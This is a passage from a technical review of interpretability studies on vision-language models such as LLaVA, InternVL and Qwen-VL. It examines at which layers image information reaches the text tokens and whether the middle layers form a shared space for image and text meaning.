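Fan and colleagues also compared image tokens with the word vectors at the input. In LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL models, they often found the names of objects in the picture from the start. They counted an object as found if its name was among the five nearest words for any token in the image. This criterion is easier to meet than the patch-by-patch judgement behind Krojer and colleagues' 32% figure.

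| Study | What the image tokens have to resemble | Where they do |
|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | Words the model could output next | Late, at relative depths of 0.78 and 0.87 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Features of text at the same layer | From a relative depth of about 0.69 |
| Wybitul and colleagues | A single word's vector at the same layer, with baselines subtracted | From layer 1, with a gap in the middle of Gemma 3 |
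| Fan and colleagues | Word vectors at the input | From entry to the middle layers |
| Krojer and colleagues | Words in captions, at any of eight layers | From entry, mostly matching the middle layers |

Most of these results are compatible. Krojer and colleagues report that image tokens change very little from layer to layer. If so, the late alignment that Venhoff and colleagues observed may come mainly from changes in the text representations. An image token that already resembles middle-layer text when it enters the model will fit layer 2's dictionary badly, because that dictionary comes from vectors still close to individual words. It will fit better at the middle layers, where the text has come to resemble it. This is an inference from two sets of models, and nobody has yet run both measurements on the same model.

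Krojer and colleagues cite the images made from layer 1 as support for their view, but the two claims differ. Wybitul and colleagues find a match with text at the same early layer, and their baselines largely explain how. If all image tokens lie in one region of the space and all text vectors in another, far away, subtracting an average from each side removes the distance between the regions. The match then depends on whether the step from a grey image to a cow points in a similar direction to the step from an average word to "cow". The two directions can be similar even when no image token is near the word. Venhoff and colleagues gave their dictionaries the original vectors, with that distance included. Training may matter as well, since the language model in Gemma 3 learned to process images and theirs did not.

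The best current interpretation is that the brown cow's image tokens already carry "cow" and "brown" when they enter the language model, in a form closer to words in a sentence than to words in isolation. A few of them then seem to turn into the corresponding output words in the late layers. This interpretation applies to individual image tokens in adapter models. None of the five studies tested a native multimodal model such as Chameleon, and comparing a whole picture prompt with a matching text prompt is a separate measurement.

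An image token may resemble text without the model using it, and Krojer and colleagues say they have not studied whether their descriptions bear on what the model does. Fan and colleagues come closest to testing whether the model uses these tokens. They sort the tokens entering the language model into about 60% that carry meaning specific to the image and about 40% that are nearly the same in every photograph or resemble no meaningful word. Deleting the 40% did not reduce performance. They then let the remaining tokens skip the language model's own processing of the image, so the text tokens received them roughly as the connector had produced them. This made almost no difference on most standard tasks, including general questions and reading text in pictures, which agrees with the small effect that Takishita and colleagues saw when they blocked attention in the language model. Performance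 did fall on a small group of tasks that depend heavily on visual detail.

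## At which layers image information passes to the text tokens

When the photograph of the brown cow enters the language model, its image tokens already encode the animal and its colour. The model predicts its answer at the last token, so attention has to move the colour information there. It can do this in two steps. First, the query tokens attend to the image tokens, and the vector at the word "cow" comes to include some information about the brown animal in the picture. At a later layer, the last token attends to the query tokens and picks up this information. The last token can also attend to the image tokens directly, to an extent that varies with the model and the task.

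Attention knockout can show at which layers each step happens. Suppose the query tokens collect the colour information at layers 8 to 12. Blocking their attention to the image tokens at those layers should then make "brown" less probable, while the same block at layer 30 should have no effect, because the query tokens already have that information.

### Two stages in the LLaVA models

Zhang and colleagues applied their sliding knockout to both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and to two later LLaVA models that accept higher-resolution images. Their main results come from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers, while the other three models have 32. They used six types of questions about real photographs from the GQA dataset, with an average of 920 examples per type. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly.

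| Question type | Example |
|---|---|
| Attribute choice | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? |
| Category choice | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? |
| Relation choice | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? |
| Comparison | What is common to the bike and the dog? |
| Logic | Are there either women or men that are running? |
| Position | In which part of the image is the dog? |

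Zhang and colleagues blocked the query tokens from attending to the image tokens at different layers and measured the probability of the correct answer. Blocking at about layers 0 to 4 lowered it by an average of around 60% across the six question types. Blocking near layer 10 lowered it by an average of around 21% for four of the types, and by less for comparison and logic questions.

Each of these layer numbers is the centre of a nine-layer window, so the two ranges of blocked layers overlap. But both drops also appeared with narrower windows, down to a single layer, and merged only as the window grew. There seem to be two separate drops, though the boundary between them is imprecise.

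GQA provides boxes around the objects in each question, so the researchers could block the patches inside and outside the boxes separately. Blocking the outside patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the inside patches caused most of the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the query tokens first receive general information about the whole picture, then information about the objects in the question. In the cow example, the query tokens would receive information about the field and sky first, and about the cow's brown flank a few layers later.

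The evidence for the second stage is better than for the first. Patches outside the boxes usually cover most of the picture, so blocking them shifts much more attention weight onto the remaining tokens than blocking the object does. Part of the 60% drop may come from this shift, in layers where the query tokens are only starting to build up a meaning, rather than from the loss of information about the scene. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern without the register tokens, which rules out one alternative explanation.

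The first stage also varies more between models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the first drop is much smaller than in the 13-billion-parameter version. In the LLaVA built on Llama 3, blocking the whole image produces what looks like a single drop, and the two stages become visible only when the patches are split into object and background.

The probability of the correct answer can also fall by 60% without accuracy falling by as much. If the probability of "brown" falls from 0.90 to 0.36 and no other word exceeds 0.36, the model still answers "brown".

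Zhang and colleagues then examined which words in the question receive the image information. For attribute and category choices, the second stage delivers much more of it to the correct option than to the wrong one. If the door is wooden, for example, image information reaches the word "wood" in the question but not "metal". The last token then draws mainly on the two options, after much of the choice between them has already been made in the question tokens. Blocking the last token from attending to "metal" makes "wood" more probable.

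In relation-choice questions, by contrast, most of the image information goes to the object names and the other words outside the options. Blocking the last token from attending to the correct option also has little effect on these questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the word order. In "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", the options come before "bed", and the causal mask prevents them from attending to anything that follows. In the attribute and category questions, the options come at the end, where they can take in the meaning of the whole question.

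In all three choice types, the answer is already a word in the question, so the image information can pass to that word's tokens. A question such as "What colour is the cow?" doesn't contain its answer, so the result may not generalise to it.

The last token receives the result in the middle layers. Blocking it from attending to the question in those layers lowered the probability of the answer for all six question types, by up to about 30% for attribute choices. Blocking it from attending to the image had little effect, except for a slight drop on position questions. Blocking it from attending to itself had almost no effect, which confirms that this token has no useful content of its own.

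Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the last token. Around the middle of the network, the probability of the lower-case answer rose from almost nothing to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. It then fell, and after layer 20 the capitalised form replaced it. They interpret this as the model computing the answer's meaning first and correcting its form later. The Llama 3 version had no lower-case phase, possibly because it starts its reply with a line break, which would call for a capital letter next.

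An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this account. They removed all image tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.6-13B and measured accuracy on six sets of questions. Accuracy did not fall, and running time dropped by about 40%. The objection about disturbed attention applies less to this test, because a disturbance would have lowered accuracy. The result indicates that the text tokens already contain the image information needed for these questions by halfway through the network.

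The researchers also tested Vicuna-13B, the text model from which LLaVA-1.5-13B was built, using detailed written captions in place of the photographs. Information from the question again reached the last token in the middle layers, so this step probably predates LLaVA's training on images. Unlike information from the image tokens, information from the captions reached the last token directly in the lower layers.

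### A narrower band in a larger model

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) studied longer answers in a much bigger model, InternVL2-76B, whose language model, Llama3-70B, has 80 layers. They asked it to "describe the image" for 80 photographs from COCO.

GPT-4 listed the objects in the normal description and in the one written under a knockout (the altered description). F1 measures how well the two lists match by combining precision (the share of objects in the altered description that are also in the normal one) and recall (the share of objects in the normal description that remain in the altered one). In one example, the normal description mentioned a pigeon, a bagel and a plastic spoon, and the altered one mentioned only the pigeon, so precision was 1, recall was 1/3 and F1 was 0.5. Human raters agreed with GPT-4 on about 96% of judgements about whether a description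 contained an object. GPT-4 does not always produce the same list, so the practical maximum is about 0.8, even when a knockout hardly changes the description.

Kaduri and colleagues first blocked attention to the image from a chosen layer upwards. F1 rose steeply as they moved the start of the block from layer 20 to layer 40, and blocking from layer 40 onwards made hardly any difference. They then allowed attention to the image only in layers 20 to 40. F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81, even when this restriction applied to both the query tokens and the generated words. About 25% of the layers are therefore enough for a nearly normal description.

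Two further knockouts, applied at every layer, distinguish the role of the query tokens from that of the words the model generates. When Kaduri and colleagues blocked only the generated words from attending to the image, F1 was 0.4, half the practical maximum. The descriptions included the main objects but lost the details. For a photograph of a cat in a bathroom sink, the model mentioned the cat and the sink but omitted the tap and the toothpaste. The query tokens must have supplied the image information that remained, although their text was only a generic request for a description.

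When Kaduri and colleagues blocked only the query tokens from attending to the image, F1 was 0. The model replied that it could not describe images, or kept repeating "I'm sorry". They see this as proof that the query tokens hold an essential compressed version of the image. But there may be a simpler explanation. The model predicts the first word of its reply at the last token of the prompt, which is one of the query tokens in this experiment. If those tokens have no access to the image, the model starts its reply as if there were no image, and once it starts to apologize, it tends to continue. The score of 0 shows that the query tokens are necessary for a normal reply, but it is weaker evidence about how much visual content they hold.

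Follow-up questions are a better test of what the query tokens store about an image. Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2 process an image with a request to describe it, then discarded the image tokens and asked yes-or-no questions that the model had to answer from the stored query tokens. Guessing would give 50%. The model reached 74% on questions about the type of scene and 73% on artworks, but only 57% on whether an object was present and 47% on both counting and colour. The stored query tokens seem to hold the general character of the image but almost nothing about colour. Adding back the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention raised the average over ten kinds of question from 61% to 81%, compared with 85% for the normal procedure.

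The two results are compatible because the query tokens contained different requests. When they asked for a description, the causal mask hid the later questions from them, so nothing in their context called for storing a colour. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the query tokens contained the question itself and could select the relevant object.

The details that the query tokens lack come from the image tokens in the middle layers. Kaduri and colleagues studied 231 objects that disappeared from the descriptions when the generated words could not attend to the image. In the normal run, as the model wrote each object's name, attention in the middle layers peaked on the object or within one token of it in almost 73% of cases. This measures only attention, but together with the knockout result it is good evidence that the model retrieves small objects from their own patches.

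They repeated the main experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found the same pattern over a wider range of layers. Layers 4 to 20, about half of the model's 32, carried most of the flow. They attribute the wider range to LLaVA's smaller size.

### Dividing the information into parts

Two studies from 2026 use partial information decomposition (PID), which tries to measure how much of the information about an answer comes from the image, from the text, or from their combination. It starts from mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. PID divides the total into four parts:

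total information = redundant + visual-only + language-only + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either the image or the text. Visual-only and language-only information is available from only one of them. Synergistic information appears only when the two are combined. Suppose a cow is equally likely to be brown or black, and the question is equally likely to be "Is the cow brown?" or "Is the cow black?". The photograph alone leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, and so does the question alone. Together they determine the answer, so all of its one bit of information is synergistic.

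Ordinary mutual information gives only three equations for the four unknowns. The total is one, and the other two are

information from the image alone = redundant + visual-only

information from the text alone = redundant + language-only

A researcher has to add a definition of one part, usually redundancy, and different definitions can give different results.

In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) applied PID at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using the same six types of GQA question. They averaged the vectors of all image tokens into one vector and those of all query tokens into another. They then compressed both, used a trained invertible network (a normalising flow) to make their distributions approximately Gaussian, and calculated the four parts from correlations.

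In LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual-only information peaked at layer 0 or 1 and then declined. Language-only information dipped around layer 13, began to rise sharply around layer 19, and made up roughly four fifths of the total at the end. The curves for LLaVA-1.6-7B were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into the language tokens and then reasons there, with little combination of the two sources (synergy). They put synergy at less than 2% of the final total, but the averages in their results, 1.28 of 22.28 bits, give nearly 6%.

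To test this account, they blocked the query tokens of LLaVA-1.6-7B from attending to the image in all 32 layers. They expected visual-only information to rise because it could no longer move, synergy to rise as the model compensated, and the total to rise too. The table gives the values in bits at the final layer, before and after the knockout.

| Question type | Visual-only | Language-only | Synergistic | Total |
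|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation choice | 0.72 → 0.85 | 21.48 → 23.14 | 0.85 → 1.07 | 23.20 → 25.20 |
| Logic | 0.84 → 0.90 | 14.09 → 14.63 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 15.45 → 16.09 |
| Position | 0.00 → 0.00 | 27.98 → 30.63 | 1.00 → 1.25 | 29.02 → 31.93 |
| Comparison | 0.08 → 0.01 | 23.23 → 23.14 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 24.40 → 24.24 |
| Attribute choice | 2.33 → 2.47 | 13.73 → 13.27 | 1.85 → 1.76 | 19.18 → 18.77 |
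| Category choice | 5.20 → 5.43 | 14.17 → 13.79 | 3.50 → 3.37 | 30.56 → 30.29 |

Only relation and logic questions meet all three predictions. Wu and colleagues had also expected weaker effects in tasks with high redundancy, where the model can reach the answer by other routes, which fits the attribute and category questions. They explain the position and comparison questions only when they present the results.

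The language-only column is a bigger problem for their account. When the query tokens can no longer attend to the image, the language-only information changes by less than 10% for every question type, and for three of the six it rises. If it were visual evidence that had moved into those tokens, it should have fallen sharply. Most of what the estimator measures at the query tokens therefore does not seem to come from the image.

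The estimator also gives an implausibly high value for logic questions. Wu and colleagues report 13.62 bits in LLaVA-1.5-7B, although the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit. Their appendix defines the target as the logit of the correct answer, which is continuous and has no such limit. But by their Gaussian formula, 13.62 bits would mean predicting that logit with a typical error of less than a ten-thousandth of its normal spread. With roughly a thousand examples, overfitting is a more likely explanation.

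The appendix also defines redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information that vision and language each carry separately. Subtracting it from both amounts must leave either the visual-only or the language-only part at zero. In most of the published values, both parts are above zero, so they cannot come from that formula alone. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and place more weight on the shape of the curves. The agreement between the two models supports the shape less than it seems to, because the same bias would affect both.

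Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, defined redundancy differently and used a different estimator. Their two sources were the image and text vectors at the input, and their target was the model's choice among a few fixed answers. To see what the model would answer from one source alone, they replaced the other with noise that matched its usual average and spread.

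Behavioural tests give some support to their results for finished models. Across 26 models, those with more synergy lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image. The rank correlation was 0.81 on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and 0.74 on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the image. It was only 0.46 and 0.40 on two sets of questions that depended more on the language model's knowledge. During the training of LLaVA-1.5, synergy stayed low while only the connector was being trained and rose once the language model was trained as well. This suggests that the language model has to learn to combine the image and the text.

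Xiu and colleagues used the logit lens to decode an answer from each layer. In both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in small Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 models, synergy appeared in the middle to late layers, often weakened near the output, and then jumped at the final layer. Language-only information generally grew until the second-to-last layer and then dropped sharply, except in the InternVL3 model. They infer that the final layer decisively fuses image and text.

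That inference is doubtful because the logit lens lagged behind a classifier on multiple-choice questions in Palacios and colleagues' test of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A late jump may only mark the point where the model converts a choice it has already made into an option letter. Xiu and colleagues had to leave out Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B because the lens gave no meaningful answers in those models' intermediate layers. Their method also replaces the model's answer with an even spread over the options whenever the permitted answers' combined score is below 0.3. This rule would record no information at a middle layer where the model has the right choice but has not yet converted it into a letter.

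Wu and colleagues find little synergy in the final layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Xiu and colleagues find a jump there. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from how they define language information. Suppose the query tokens contain the cow's colour by layer 25. Wu and colleagues measure those tokens at layer 25, so they would count "brown" as language-only information. Xiu and colleagues compare the original inputs, neither of which gives the answer by itself, so they would count it as synergy. Neither classification identifies the layer at which the colour information reached the query tokens.

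### The results by relative depth

| Study | Model | Result | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B (40 layers) | First drop, mainly background patches | 0–4 | 0–0.10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B (40 layers) | Second drop, mainly object patches | Around 10 | 0.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-13B (40 layers) | Accuracy intact without image tokens | Last 20 | From 0.50 |
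| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B (80 layers) | Attention to the image here is enough | 20–40 | 0.25–0.50 |
| Kaduri and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Most of the flow | 4–20 | 0.13–0.63 |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Language-only information starts to surge | Around 19 | 0.59 |
| Xiu and colleagues | Four models | Synergy jumps | Final layer | 1.00 |

The knockout and removal experiments agree most closely on where the transfer ends. In LLaVA and InternVL2, the text tokens largely stop depending on the image at a relative depth of about 0.5 or 0.6. Neo and colleagues' late knockout in LLaVA-1.5 still removed some correct answers, possibly because their open-ended questions about small objects require the model to use the image again in later layers.

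The knockout results also consistently show that much of the useful transfer takes place between about 0.15 and 0.5 of relative depth. Zhang and colleagues' second drop is towards the lower end of this range, and the band in InternVL2 covers the rest. The two PID studies add little evidence about where the transfer happens. The surge in language-only information begins after the transfer has mostly ended, so it may reflect later processing of what the query tokens already hold. The lens could plausibly explain the jump in the final layer.

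The studies disagree about the first layers. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking attention to the image in these layers caused the largest loss, even though the query tokens could still attend to it in later layers. In InternVL2, Kaduri and colleagues blocked the whole first quarter of the network and the descriptions hardly changed. LLaVA-1.5-7B falls in between, with a small first drop in one study and little flow before layer 4 in the other. Both the models and the measures differ, and the probability of one word can fall a long way before a list of objects changes. Settling the matter would require running both tests on the same model with the same questions.

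Relative depth may also exaggerate the difference between the two models. The band spans a quarter of the layers in InternVL2 and half in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is 20 layers and 16 layers respectively. The transfer may need a fairly constant number of layers, which would be a smaller share of a deeper network, but two models are too few to tell.

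## The intermediate layers as a shared region for image and text meaning

A photograph of a brown cow and the sentence "A brown cow stands in a field" enter a VLM as very different vectors. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the early layers bring both into a shared space, the middle layers compute in that space, and the last layers turn the result into output words. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that an area in the brain's temporal lobe combines meaning from sight, hearing and other sources.

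### The evidence for a hub

The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that inputs with the same meaning have more similar vectors than unrelated inputs:

similarity(cow photograph, cow caption) > similarity(cow photograph, unrelated caption)

Wu and colleagues use a relative test because the raw similarity of two vectors with thousands of entries is hard to interpret. The second part of their claim is that the language that dominated training, usually English, anchors the shared space. When the text model Llama-3 processes Chinese text, its vectors between about layers 17 and 31 are closer to the English word for what comes next than to the Chinese word. The pattern reverses in a model trained mainly on Chinese.

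For images, they took 1,000 photographs with captions and measured the cosine similarity of each pair at every layer of LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, subtracting the average for mismatched pairs. Matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones in both models. They also gave LLaVA images of a single colour and applied the logit lens to the image tokens. In the intermediate layers, the nearest word was the name of the colour up to about 20% of the time. The result for photographs in Chameleon was weaker. Image tokens matched the label of the object shown better than a random label in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

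The relative test is also easy to pass, because a photograph of a cow could be slightly closer to a caption about cows than to one about boats even if image and text vectors were far apart.

Palacios and colleagues call this evidence correlational, but Wu and colleagues ran one intervention on images. They showed Chameleon an image with two colours and, from a chosen layer upwards, replaced the image tokens of one colour with a vector. This vector was the output matrix's entry for a third colour's name minus its entry for the old colour's name. They counted a success only if Chameleon then named both the new colour and the untouched one, which ruled out cases where it was simply biased towards the inserted word. At the best layer, more than 80% of the 48 cases succeeded. Chameleon can therefore use an English colour word at an image position. It is less clear whether it normally represents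 colour that way, since the inserted vectors stay the same at every later layer, which would not happen with a photograph.

### Skipping layers for the image tokens

Palacios and colleagues tested seven VLMs and give most of their detailed results for three: LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL2-8B, and the 4-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (OneVision-4B), which has 36 layers. They used layer skipping, which includes an attention knockout over the skipped layers, on six sets of 2,000 questions about images.

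Skipping the first six layers left all three models above 90% of their normal performance, on the scale where 0 is the performance of a model with no image. When the skip covered about half of the network, performance fell to 0. Skipping five layers at a time did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 16 in OneVision and layer 12 in InternVL2. Skipping five layers at the very beginning or end had no effect.

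In OneVision, from about layer 6 to layer 12, skipping does great damage but blocking attention alone does none. The language model must be doing something useful to the image tokens there before any text token attends to them. In LLaVA, the two interventions take effect at the same layers, so the blocked attention could account for most of the damage from skipping. That would fit Fan and colleagues' finding that image tokens can bypass the language model's processing with little loss in performance on most tasks.

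With text, by contrast, skipping just a few early layers brought performance on six text-only benchmarks close to guessing. Palacios and colleagues suggest that the early layers assemble word fragments into words and phrases, which image tokens don't need. Krojer and colleagues' finding that image tokens already resemble middle-layer text when they enter the language model is consistent with this. But the two tests aren't directly comparable, because the text-only test also skips layers for the question and the last token, while the image test runs both through every layer. A fairer test would replace the image with a caption and skip layers only for the caption.

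### Which pictures end up close together

If the middle layers hold meaning, pictures of the same kind of thing should have similar vectors there. To measure this, Palacios and colleagues asked the models to classify photographs from seven datasets, choosing from ten classes listed as options A to J. They then calculated label overlap, the share of the 30 photographs with the closest last-token vectors that belong to the same class as the original. If 27 of a cow photograph's 30 nearest neighbours also show cows, its label overlap is 0.9. Ten equally sized classes arranged at random would give about 0.1.

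They also shuffled the options, so that "cow" might be option A for one photograph and option D for the next. This separates grouping by meaning from grouping by answer letter. Average label overlap rose through the early layers and peaked at about 0.9, at layer 12 in LLaVA, layer 20 in OneVision and layer 16 in InternVL2. These layers are at relative depths of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The overlap then fell below 0.4 as the vectors regrouped by the letter of the correct option.

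In each of the three models, the peak comes four layers after the centre of the window of layers that is most damaging to skip. One would expect this order if the last token's vector can reflect the class only after the image information has reached the text.

### Information imbalance

Label overlap shows that the vectors for photographs of cows are near one another, but they could still be far from the vectors for sentences about cows. Palacios and colleagues therefore ran each question once with the photograph and once with a caption in its place, and compared the last token's vectors. They wanted a measure that could also detect whether one version carries more information than the other.

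They chose information imbalance, which Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, had introduced for choosing the most informative features in scientific data. For each of N items, one finds its nearest neighbour among the image vectors and looks up how close that neighbour is among the text vectors, with rank 1 for the closest. Then

imbalance from image to text = (2 / N²) × sum of the ranks

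Suppose there are three items: a brown cow, a black cow and a brown horse. The brown cow's nearest neighbour is the horse among the image vectors and the black cow among the text vectors. The black cow and the horse are each closest to the brown cow in both sets. The brown cow's image neighbour, the horse, therefore has rank 2 among the text vectors, and the other two image neighbours have rank 1. The ranks add up to 4, so the imbalance is 2/9 × 4 = 0.89.

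Perfect agreement gives 0.67 with three items. With 3,000 items, it gives less than 0.001, while two unrelated sets of vectors give about 1 because their average rank is half of N.

Three items can't show that the measure is asymmetric, because whenever the nearest neighbours disagree, the rank changes by exactly one in each direction. Glielmo and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with many points scattered along a winding curve, on which a point's height determines its horizontal position but not the reverse. For one point, the nearest neighbour by height is the 7th nearest horizontally, while the nearest neighbour horizontally is the 35th nearest by height. The imbalance from height to horizontal position is therefore lower, and height is more informative.

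The same could happen with cows if the text vectors encoded species and colour but the image vectors encoded only species. Items with similar text vectors would also have similar image vectors, but two neighbouring image vectors could belong to cows of different colours, whose text vectors are further apart. The imbalance would therefore be lower from text to image than from image to text.

After instruction tuning, Palacios and colleagues found low imbalance in both directions in the middle layers. The text vectors were more informative on average, most clearly in layers 17 to 27 of OneVision. Some of the agreement must come from the question, which is the same in both versions. But the question was also the same before tuning, when the agreement was much weaker, so it cannot explain the increase.

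| Model | Most damaging skip (centre) | Peak label overlap | Image and text versions most alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | 8 | 12 | 6–13 |
| OneVision-4B (36 layers) | 16 | 20 | 16–22 |
| InternVL2-8B (32 layers) | 12 | 16 | 8–13 |

All of these alignment results concern the last token. Palacios and colleagues also compared the image tokens with the tokens of a caption in LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaging over each set of tokens and over both directions of the imbalance. Imbalance was lowest, meaning agreement was best, in the late layers, at 0.14, compared with 0.33 in the middle layers and 0.44 in the early ones. The late layers were also the best aligned before tuning, at 0.13. Tuning improved the middle layers by about 30%. The evidence for a shared region in the middle of the network therefore mainly concerns the last token, where the model gathers the answer. The image tokens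 come to resemble text later, as Neo's and Venhoff's teams also found with other methods.

### Training only the middle layers

If instruction tuning works mainly by aligning images with text in the middle layers, training those layers alone should be enough. Palacios and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B and OneVision-4B, whose training data and code are public. They trained layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA and layers 8 to 25 of OneVision, and left the language model's other layers unchanged. For comparison, they trained all the other layers instead, along with the model's input and output word vectors. They also trained the connector in every run and the vision encoder in the OneVision runs. The table gives each score as a percentage of the score from training all layers.

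| | LLaVA, layers 6–16 | LLaVA, other layers | OneVision, layers 8–25 | OneVision, other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Choosing the right caption | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All 20 benchmarks | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
| Training time | 86.1 | 92.4 | 75.7 | 79.0 |

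The middle layers did better overall in both models, although in LLaVA the comparison run trained ten more layers. Palacios and colleagues also trained blocks of eight consecutive layers at different depths, and those in the early to middle part of the network gave the best results.

They then asked whether the advantage was larger on tasks that depend more on the image. They defined

image reliance = (score with image − score without image) / score with image

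InternVL2-8B, for example, scores 81.7 on the English version of MMBench with the images and 21.0 without them, a reliance of 0.74. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it scores 97.1 with the images and 74.4 without them, a reliance of 0.23. Palacios and colleagues averaged reliance over four VLMs. Across 18 benchmarks, this average had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the advantage of training the middle layers, in both LLaVA and OneVision.

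This correlation is moderate and leaves out the two captioning benchmarks because captioning is impossible without the image. Those tasks rely on the image most, yet training the middle layers brought little advantage on them (1.4 points in LLaVA and −0.7 in OneVision). Including them would probably have weakened the correlation.

### Whether the best layers to train are where integration happens

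The comparison runs are a problem for the claim that integration happens in the middle layers. Training everything except layers 6 to 16 still gave 93.7% of the result from full training in LLaVA and 98.0% in OneVision. If images and text could combine only in layers adapted by instruction tuning, these models should have failed badly.

Palacios and colleagues report no run with the whole language model frozen, so it is unclear how much of the 93.7% depends on training any of its layers. OneVision's developers had also trained the complete model on 85 million image–text pairs before instruction tuning, which may have left little to learn during tuning.

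Some of LLaVA's deficit may be unrelated to images. On six text-only benchmarks, the run that trained the outer layers kept 91.7% of the fully trained model's performance, against 99.4% for the run that trained the middle layers. Most of the loss came from CommonsenseQA, where accuracy fell from 60.5% to 41.9%, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it fell from 41.6% to 35.5%. Training the outer layers seems to have damaged the language model generally, which would also lower its scores on questions about images. OneVision lost nothing on the text benchmarks, and its two runs differed by only 2.4 points on the image benchmarks.

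An earlier experiment gives a more direct reason for doubt. In *Activating Distributed Visual Region within LLMs for Efficient and Effective Vision-Language Training and Inference*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained selected layers of Bunny-Llama-3-8B-V, a 32-layer adapter model, by adding small trainable matrices to each one. Training eight layers spread evenly through the network achieved about 99% of the result from training all 32. Training eight consecutive layers did worse, with 97% for each of the two lower quarters, 96% for the third, and 92% for the top quarter (94% when the average is recalculated from the ten published scores). Eight evenly spread layers also reached 99% in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

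So training either a compact middle region or a scattered set of layers is enough. Only two of the eight layers trained in Bunny, layers 8 and 12, would fall within LLaVA's range of 6 to 16. Training the final layer alone still gave 91.9%. Changing the final layer cannot affect the layers below it, so those layers must already have been passing image information to the text using weights learned from text alone, with help from the connector.

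Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse. They took a finished LLaVA and returned a quarter of its layers at a time to the weights of Vicuna, the text model it came from. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the right text better. On questions about scanned documents, perplexity rose from 30.6 to 38.5 when they reverted the lowest quarter and to 32.4 when they reverted the second, but fell when they reverted either of the upper two. On questions about text in images, it fell whichever quarter they reverted. Reverting all the layers raised it to 175.1 on the documents and from 2.4 to 80.8 on the text in images. Tuning therefore matters a great deal overall, though no single quarter of the tuned weights is essential.

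Fine-tuning shows where changing the weights helps most. A layer can be essential for processing images while using weights it learned from text, in which case training it further adds little. Because each layer works on the output of earlier layers, changing one layer can also compensate for leaving another unchanged. The skipping experiments are stronger evidence for the role of the middle layers because they interfere with the computation in a trained model.

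Llama-3.2-Vision-90B allows a cleaner version of the test because it receives image information through separate cross-attention layers, and its developers kept the language model's weights fixed during training on images. Palacios and colleagues selectively switched off these cross-attention layers. The model performed at 103.5% of its normal level with only those between layers 10 and 65 active, and at 39.5% with only the others active.

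The second figure is about what one would expect from a model given no image. On the four multiple-choice benchmarks in this test, Llama kept 34.0% with only the outer cross-attention layers, and InternVL2-8B kept about 39% with no image. The gap here is far larger than in the fine-tuning runs and is good evidence that Llama needs the image in that range of layers. But the range is wide, and the test shows where image information has to enter the language model, which is only part of what "integration" means.

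### Whether image and text vectors share neighbourhoods

A shared space might also mean that image and text tokens lie close together. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) looked for regions where they do in *Through the LENS*. They ran captioned photographs through LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B and collected similar numbers of image and text vectors at three layers. They then fitted a statistical model that divides the vectors at each layer into 8,192 small regions, each with a centre and ten directions in which its members vary. They called a region mixed if neither image nor text vectors made up at least 80% of its members.

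| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 mixed regions (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

In both models, fewer than 1% of the regions were mixed at the middle layer, and the highest share at any layer was below 6%. Changing the number of regions or the 80% threshold changed the counts but not the pattern across layers. Kachko and colleagues link the early mixing in Qwen3-VL to its design, which adds image features from several depths of the encoder to the first layers of the language model.

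A region that mixes images and text does not always represent a shared concept. One region in Qwen3-VL contains both pictures of polar bears and text about them. But a LLaVA region labelled as space exploration includes text examples about a tennis player and a pop artist who each "launch" something, and another Qwen3-VL region has a label about the word "so".

Image and text vectors therefore mostly occupy separate regions in the middle layers. This rules out the simplest kind of semantic hub, in which a cow's image token and the word "cow" are neighbours. It does not refute the semantic hub hypothesis, since the relative test allows for a distance between image and text vectors.

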